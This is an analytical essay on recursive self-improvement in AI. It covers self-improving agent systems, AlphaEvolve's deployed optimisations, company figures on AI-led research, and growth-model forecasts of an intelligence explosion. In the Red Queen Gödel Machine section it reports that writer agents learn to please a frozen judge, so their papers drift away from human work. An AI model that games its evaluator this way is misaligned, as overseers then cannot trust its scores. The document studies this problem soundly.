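*MetaSkill-Evolve* compared two ways of improving written skills for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, one with a fixed improvement procedure and one with a procedure that also evolved. Letting the procedure evolve raised accuracy on held-out questions by 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 8.1 points on SealQA. On a third benchmark, accuracy rose from 92.31% to 94.23%. These percentages fit a test of 52 questions, in which case the gain was one question. The comparison shows that revising the procedure helped during the run, but it doesn't apply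 the early and late procedures to the same starting point, as a swap test would.

*RSIFlow* (2026) does apply successive versions of a meta agent to the same initial task agent. The scores are averages over two benchmarks per field:

| Who improved the task agent | Coding | Tool use | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting score) | 48.25 | 29.70 | 34.52 |
| Meta agent, version 0 | 48.30 | 30.40 | 44.62 |
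| Meta agent, version 1 | 46.32 | 31.16 | 45.04 |
| Meta agent, version 2 | 67.90 | 31.51 | 43.99 |

If improvement compounded, each version would add more than the one before. In question answering, the original version produced almost all of the gain of about 10 points. In tool use, the gains grew by only fractions of a point. In coding, version 1 made the agent slightly worse, and version 2 raised its score by almost 20 points. Version 2 was the only one of the three to choose a different type of intervention, so its success may come from one good decision rather than a steadily improving method.

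### Changing the judge as well

None of these systems changes its evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that every kind of self-improvement depends on how reliable its feedback is, and some tasks have no good test. For example, there is no automatic test of whether a newly written paper is good, but a program could learn to judge papers from collections with known conference decisions, and then guide another program that writes them. The risk is that a system that chooses its own evaluator will choose one that gives high scores too easily.

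Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to prevent this by letting the judge change only at set times and only after passing an outside test. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one judge stays frozen and scores all the writers, so that their scores are comparable.
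2. Meanwhile, the search also evolves rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the judge if it has done better on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, and rescores old writers only when it needs them again.

To compare judges, the system uses a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For a judge with *S* right answers and *F* wrong ones, the estimate is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution

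Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*)

A judge that answers 9 of 10 questions correctly gets an estimated score of about 0.64, and one that answers 85 of 100 correctly gets about 0.78, so a short lucky streak doesn't put a judge ahead. If every judge's estimated score is within η of its true score on the anchor, the new judge's true score is at most 2η below the old one's.

Real acceptance decisions anchor the paper reviewers, and grades from human experts anchor the proof graders. In coding, tests anchor the programmer, and patches that people accepted or rejected anchor a separate code reviewer. But the guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. Writers learn to please the current judge, and their papers may come to differ from anything a human submitted. Iacob and colleagues therefore collect the machine-written papers that a replaced judge had accepted, and reward later judges for rejecting them.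 The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine-written papers, but the method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, and nobody has checked each one.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, an agent using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks. The baseline, a version of Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method and fixed evaluators, solved 75.0%. Both percentages would fit a test of 28 or 56 tasks, so the gap would be two or four tasks. In paper writing, the share of papers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI reviewers decided which papers to accept.

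In some experiments, the tasks changed instead of the judge. Using the same robot problem as *Hyperagents*, Iacob and colleagues put a progressively larger obstacle in the walking robot's path after the first epoch. All five searches then produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five under the unchanged task, and the average test score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. The sample is small, but the result suggests that harder practice can lead to more general solutions.

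These experiments test whether a changing evaluator leads to better agents. The meta agent can change in the baseline too, so the results don't show whether the system's later meta agents are better at improving agents than its earlier ones.

### Learning without task scores

SelfSearch searches without task scores. The agent reads records of earlier edits, including the reasoning, the tool calls and what went wrong, then edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy does the next round of editing. Yang and colleagues expected self-editing to exercise skills that ordinary repairs also need, such as reading unfamiliar code and diagnosing failures.

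Two lines of agents ran side by side for ten generations. One was told to add missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing plans. Each could read the other's latest record. In one case, the first line wrote a text-search tool, the second wrote a tool for reading the records, and each copied the other's tool a generation later.

Yang and colleagues tested the final agents on three coding benchmarks with two families of models. The average of the two lines beat the starting agent in all six combinations, by between 1.2 and 7.3 percentage points. The whole search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek models and $6.52 with GPT models. They also repeated the search with the starting agent making every edit, and once more without the records. The table shows the average success of the two lines on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

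| Search | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records of earlier edits | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The evolving improver beat the fixed one with both families, but only by the equivalent of two to four tasks. Each condition had one search, so the difference could easily be luck. Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

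SelfSearch also shows what can happen without a task score. In the first GPT line, the last four generations of changes all concerned reading and filtering the records of earlier edits. The agents never used the record reader on the benchmark tasks. A better reader might lead to better edits later, but without feedback from real tasks, the search can't test whether it does.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, ELITE, which combines changes instead of passing on one agent's edits. A model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and each is built separately from the same parent. The model then compares the seven programs, looks for changes that work together, and writes one new version that includes them. If this version passes a set of automatic checks, it becomes the next parent.

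With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results were as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks as feedback, so their scores in the first column are for tasks they had trained on. ELITE had seen none of these tasks but nearly matched their scores, and it cost about $8, compared with $45 and $30. Its lead on the other two benchmarks suggests that the older methods had overfitted. Several of ELITE's researchers also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so they had little reason to run it badly.

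"Evaluation-free" is a slight exaggeration for both systems. ELITE checks that each new version compiles, loads, keeps the required interfaces and can complete a simple run. Without these checks, its average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. SelfSearch agents test their edits as they work, and the surrounding software checks that the final version loads. People also wrote SelfSearch's instructions and revised them after reading logs from pilot runs, much as Lenat judged Eurisko's results by hand.

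Another source of outside information is the language model's training. The first tools that SelfSearch added, such as replacing an exact piece of text and viewing selected lines, resemble those of earlier coding agents. The DGM found much the same tools with the help of test scores. A model trained on examples of good coding agents may not need scores to fix a poor one, but those examples will probably stop helping once the agent is as good as they are.

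### Whether the gains compound

The four main studies measured different things:

| Study | Length of the search | Tests kept out of the search | Evidence that the improver got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* | 100 iterations, then 50 or 200 in a new field | New tasks and a new field | Large gain in a swap test |
| Iacob and colleagues | About 21 agents per run in reward design | New tasks | Not measured separately |
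| Yang and colleagues | 10 generations | Three benchmarks | 1.7 to 2.9 points over a fixed improver |
| Ren and colleagues | 10 generations | Three benchmarks | Not measured separately |

All four tested their agents on tasks not used in the search, which rules out the simplest kinds of overfitting. None of them repeated the swap test with a series of improvers to see whether the gains grow from one improver to the next, and the gains did not grow steadily across the versions compared in *RSIFlow*.

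A single run is weaker evidence, but it also suggests that improvements don't compound. Ren and colleagues scored every version in one ELITE run after the run had finished. The first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four accepted changes added 5.0 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. In the other five generations, the system either failed to put together a set of proposals or produced a version that failed the checks.

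Six of the seven separate proposals behind that first change scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so almost any sensible edit fixed what was wrong with the starting agent. Progress was more gradual when Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. Neither pattern proves that the improver stayed the same, because the remaining faults may have been harder to find.

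In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey posted in September 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They write that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The swap test in *Hyperagents* supports the first part of this conclusion. ELITE appeared after the survey, but its results don't establish such self-improvement either, because its largest gain came from the first change it accepted, which the unmodified starting agent had made.

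## What deployed systems show inside AI companies

Since at least the spring of 2024, Google has assigned work to the machines in its data centres using a rule found by AlphaEvolve, the program-evolving system described earlier. The agents in the last two sections only had to do well on benchmarks, but this rule runs all day on real machines.

### AlphaEvolve in production

A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Google's scheduling software, Borg, therefore has to match jobs to machines so that little capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that rates how well each machine suits a job. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that engineers can easily read and debug it. For scale, Alphabet, Google's parent company,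 expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Saving 0.7% of that would be about $1.4 billion.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program for one heavy calculation, that multiplies large matrices when Google trains its Gemini language models. The matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into blocks, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received only measured running times, with no description of the hardware, and still beat the experts' division into blocks by 23% on average. Google DeepMind says this shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and that such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

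AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Chip designers had already heavily optimised this circuit. The change had to pass a check that the new circuit computes the same results as the old one, and Google then included it in an upcoming chip.

Although Google made all these measurements itself, they are fairly good evidence that the new programs work better, because engineers can run the old and new versions of a kernel on the same hardware. The measurements don't show how much evolutionary search contributed. People chose the problems, supplied the evaluators and decided what to deploy, and the announcement reports no comparison with independent sampling or with engineers who had the same time and computing power.

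### How far a faster kernel can go

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, relates a gain in one part of a job to the time for the whole job. If the part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

If a 23% speed-up means that *s* = 1.23, the kernel now takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. This saving shortened the whole of training by 1%, so

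*p* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

If Google instead meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, *p* is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Under either reading, the kernel accounted for only about 4 to 5% of Gemini's training time. The 1% is presumably rounded, and if the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be between about 2 and 8%.

On the first reading, cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have shortened training by only 5.3%, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that. A second 23% speed-up would save another 0.8% of the original training time, and a third would save less than 0.7%. AlphaEvolve can move on to other parts of training, but it needs a new target each time the current one takes up too little time to matter. It also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, but the effect on a whole job can't be calculated because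 Google DeepMind doesn't say what share of any job's time that kernel takes up.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, so when it speeds up Gemini's training, it closes a loop of the kind Drexler called recursive technology improvement. But the loop is weak. If every new generation of Gemini found another 1% saving in training time, ten generations would shorten a 100-day training run to about 90 days. The gains would accelerate only if each model were better than the last at finding savings, and a model doesn't become better at this just because its training took a day less. Google could use the spare day for more training or another experiment, but the benefit would probably be small.

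### A year later

In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a report on AlphaEvolve's impact, also titled *AlphaEvolve*. It describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The other results include the following:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rules for what to discard from a cache, a small store of fast memory | Better rules in two days instead of months |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less data written to storage for each unit requested |
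| Compilers, which translate source code for the machine | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| A large language-type model at Klarna, a payments company | Training twice as fast, with better quality |
| Models of the forces between atoms at Schrödinger, a software company | Training and use about four times as fast |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient than the previous solution |

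Doubling the training speed of Klarna's model is a far larger gain than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already worked on Gemini's code for years, while a customer's code may have had obvious inefficiencies left. If so, a large gain at a new customer is better evidence of inefficient starting code than of an effective search.

Google DeepMind selected these cases as AlphaEvolve's most significant successes, and the report doesn't give how many searches failed or what the successful ones cost. It also doesn't describe the tests behind the customers' results. Independent evidence should become easier to get because any Google Cloud customer can now use the system, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in July in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

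### How much of the research AI leads

In most use of AI to build AI, a researcher asks an agent to write some code or run an experiment, looks at the result and decides what to do next. This is not evolutionary search, because there is no archive of competing designs and no automatic evaluator picks which ones to build on.

Companies often report how much of this work AI does. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* cites the best-known figure, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. This figure covers only writing code, but researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

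Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic had no comparable group of researchers working without Claude.

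Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much 26% could speed up research. Suppose the work that Claude leads would otherwise have taken 26% of the researchers' time, and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to lead work that would otherwise take half of the researchers' time.

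The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or it could be close to zero. For example, if researchers do the same 74 units of work as before and Claude adds 26 units of small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude leads 26% of the total without saving anyone time. Some of those experiments may be valuable, but the index doesn't measure their value.

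In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This fits the calculation above, but progress could still be 50% faster or no faster at all. Anthropic also made this assessment itself, and it can't rerun the same months without Claude, so it has to separate the effect of AI from those of new staff, more computing power and earlier ideas that happened to work.

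OpenAI set itself the milestone of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached this milestone by its own measurements. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Reaching the milestone shows that the system can do certain tasks, but how much it speeds up OpenAI's research also depends on how long people spend specifying those tasks and correcting the results.

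Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the last stage of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. An estimate of weeks saved is more useful than a share of code, but it depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without the model.

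### What Google said in November 2026

Google's recent claims come from two interviews with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. The first was an episode of the company's own podcast, *Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu* (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own. In some stages of the research, they test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. Google wants the agents' share to grow but hasn't disclosed how large it is, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*.

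Even an exact percentage would measure only what goes into the research. It would be some evidence of what Google's managers expect, because computing power is scarce and a company short of it is unlikely to give agents much if it thinks they will waste it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Big Technology podcast that Google's cloud business is giving up revenue so that AI research has enough computing power. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* also quotes him as saying that today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024. But to know whether the agents use computing power well, someone would have to compare their experiments with those that researchers would have run on the same machines.

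The other interview appeared in the *Financial Times* at the end of November. In it, Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement had helped produce the recent leap in Gemini's abilities and the faster pace of releases, according to both Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) and Mathur's article. He added that Google would keep human oversight of the process.

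In the podcast, Pichai had said that recursive self-improvement was still some way off, according to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*. The two statements are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" can mean either any use of AI to build better AI or a complete loop that runs without people. Pichai makes this distinction himself, saying that such loops already run alongside human researchers in several parts of model development, but that Google is "pretty far from the end state". Google has published no measurements of whether each Gemini is better than the last at producing improvements.

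Kavukcuoglu gave the *Financial Times* no details of how the method works. Xataka reports that he attributed much of the improvement in Gemini 4 to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change. In an earlier interview, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he said that much of the work in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back a year or more, and that several lines of research then produced results together. Some of that older work may have involved AI, so these delays don't rule out a large contribution from it. But because of the delays, a burst of good releases just after agents took on more of the research is weak evidence that the agents caused it.

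### Two research questions for an agent

Outside researchers can't repeat any of these company measurements, but they can give an agent a complete research project and see what it produces. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two authors of each submission also coauthored the study. The agent received each paper's central question without the paper, and the original authors later graded its answer as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have drifted from what the model was built to handle.

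The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model calls, access to graphics processors and the web, and six days, including a one-day extension. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, grant the extension and ask for a more readable version of each paper. The agent did the rest, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashed machines, and running hundreds of experiments and checks. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

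The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's first ideas resembled their own, but it abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The agent left more than half of each project's budget for model calls unspent.

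The agent's AI reviewers also noticed many of the same faults. One reviewer of the second paper wrote that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not show that there was nothing to find. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, they could act as the evaluator in a search. Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar possibility for reinforcement learning, but caution that their experiment can't show how accurate the reviewers are. Both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

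Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not specific to one model or scaffold. But Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, and AI companies may have better scaffolds for research than the general-purpose ones in this experiment. The study also didn't test people under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and a paper that a good researcher wrote in six days might also have been rejected.

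These results are compatible with a rapid rise in the share of research that AI leads. An agent that does all of a project's engineering can account for much of the work even if a poor choice in the first few hours makes the project fail. A company can avoid some of these failures by having people make those early choices, as OpenAI does with its research intern.

How much the failures affect the pace of AI development depends on what kind of research drives it. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of small language models. They say nobody knows how much frontier progress comes from such tasks. If most of it does, AI could speed up development considerably without getting better at open-ended research, but if progress depends mainly on choosing good questions and recognising when an approach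 has failed, more automated engineering would help much less.

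## Growth models and forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Economists who study self-improving AI start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises the level of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. The model expresses AI's improvement of AI as a growth rate, which may rise, stay level or fall.

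### From research effort to a growth rate

Let A be software capability, meaning how much AI software achieves on a given set of chips, and let R be the effort that goes into research. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to more effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. At a lower value the gain is smaller, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

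Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

g = c·R^λ / A^β

As long as people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that software twice as capable does twice as much research on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

g = k·A^(λ−β)

with k another constant. Growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, that factor is about 0.87 for λ = 1.2 and about 1.23 for λ = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

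| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Sixth | 6 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Eleventh | 3 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

In the left-hand column, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real process can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

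The middle column is ordinary exponential growth. A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially without exploding. In the right-hand column, A still grows without limit and every system builds a better successor, but the pace keeps falling. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he in effect assumed that λ is larger than β.

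### What the equation leaves out

R is a single number here, but research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers, they might just wait longer for the same machines. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think a runaway loop is possible despite this problem and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. One reason, summarised in the linkpost *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, is that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient. For example, doubling efficiency would cut a four-month training run to two months.

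That works only if the better algorithms help at a fixed scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that progress in algorithms has mostly benefited large training runs. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where T is the computing power used for training. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing until the company also gets more chips. A possible reply is that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI that had to work with a fixed number of chips might look for other methods and find them.

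Chips also need electricity, money and land, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the equation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which helps growth by paying for more chips. An AI company's computing power therefore depends partly on its earlier software.

Tasks that people still do and results that are hard to evaluate also limit progress. AI should help most where results are quick to check, as with making a kernel faster, and least where testing requires a long training run, as with a new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, with fast progress until the part that AI can improve nears its ceiling (a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast) or until the other parts account for most of the running time, as in the Amdahl calculation for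 Gemini. They also think AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at anything else.

### Estimating the returns

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate, the growth in R^λ must have been just enough to offset the growth in A^β, and therefore

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R).

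The available figures are rough. By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. Estimates that cover the whole process of making a model, not only the first stage of training, put the reduction at 3.5- to 10-fold a year. As for effort, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1, the threshold in the simple model.

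Besides the threshold, the model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organisation Forethought, needs three numbers: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how quickly adding more parallel workers stops helping. A variation on the table above shows why the initial speed-up is so important. Suppose full automation makes research ten times as fast from the start and software can double ten times in all. With λ = 1.2, software reaches its limit in 7 months. With λ = 0.7, growth never accelerates after the initial jump, but software still improves a thousandfold in about three years.

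Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that software twice as capable does twice as much research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software efficiency) > 1

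The first factor is the ratio λ/β, which they set to 1. The third is about 6.5, because models trained with 2.7 times the computing power (one unit on the natural log scale) score about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each new ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

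To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit, and for the newer one they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain per point is then

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

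This conclusion depends on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. At 1.4, the gain per point is only 2%, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. But the recent gain per point could also be higher than 9%, which is an average over all 16 points. If the whole gain came in the last eight, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. And if software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold while effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%.

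In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I put more trust in the list of quantities they want AI companies to publish than in the 9%.

### Yudkowsky and Chollet on returns

Before anyone had figures like these, the debate relied on analogies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the key question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. His main evidence that the return could be high is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet humans can do far more. Our ancestors' brains also kept growing over several million years, which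 natural selection would not have favoured if each increase had been worth much less than the one before.

The argument makes it less likely that intelligence hits sharply diminishing returns just above the chimpanzee level. The fossil record can show that better brains were useful to their owners, which corresponds to the step from better software to higher capability. But early humans did not design their own brains, so the record provides no evidence about the return step, from higher capability to finding the next improvement, which is the factor Cunningham and colleagues know least about. People with larger brains also inherited more culture from their ancestors, which makes the effects of brain size and culture hard to separate.

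François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone would soon run into limits set by these. He noted that people with extremely high IQs don't usually achieve extraordinary things, and that it takes a civilisation, not one person, to build an AI. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces tools and knowledge that help produce more science, yet its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

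Chollet's first argument is strongest against a single isolated machine. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and give them its code, records and chips, so the copies have much of the environment that human researchers have. The range of human IQs is also narrow compared with the difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

Chollet's argument from science is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth takes ever more research. The usual reply is correct that better AI software produces more AI research, whereas better wheat doesn't produce more plant scientists, so R can rise by itself. But if a field's results grow more slowly than the effort that goes into it, λ/β is below 1, and in the simple model growth slows down even when AI supplies all the effort. Chollet's argument therefore applies to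 AI if λ/β for software is below 1, and the current estimate of about 1 is too uncertain to tell.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most important evidence since Cunningham and colleagues' paper comes from four METR researchers, who spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published their report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

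METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mainly by assisting people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of the report's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. Allowing for such problems, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees said they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because employees gave their answers little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

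Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could help competitors speed up too. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

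Even if the figure is right, a doubled pace doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that staff and chips keep pushing capability up at the old rate, and that every unit of progress leads to another half unit by speeding up research. The half unit leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

Progress settles at twice its old pace. If each unit led to a whole further unit or more, the sum would have no limit. One measurement of the pace can't show whether a company is levelling off at 2 times its old pace or passing through that level on the way to 10 times. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in the second finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

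The report still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecast dates several times in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that models can complete. They used it to forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would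 need from three years to one. The one-year figure is a judgement, since nobody has measured what task length would be enough.

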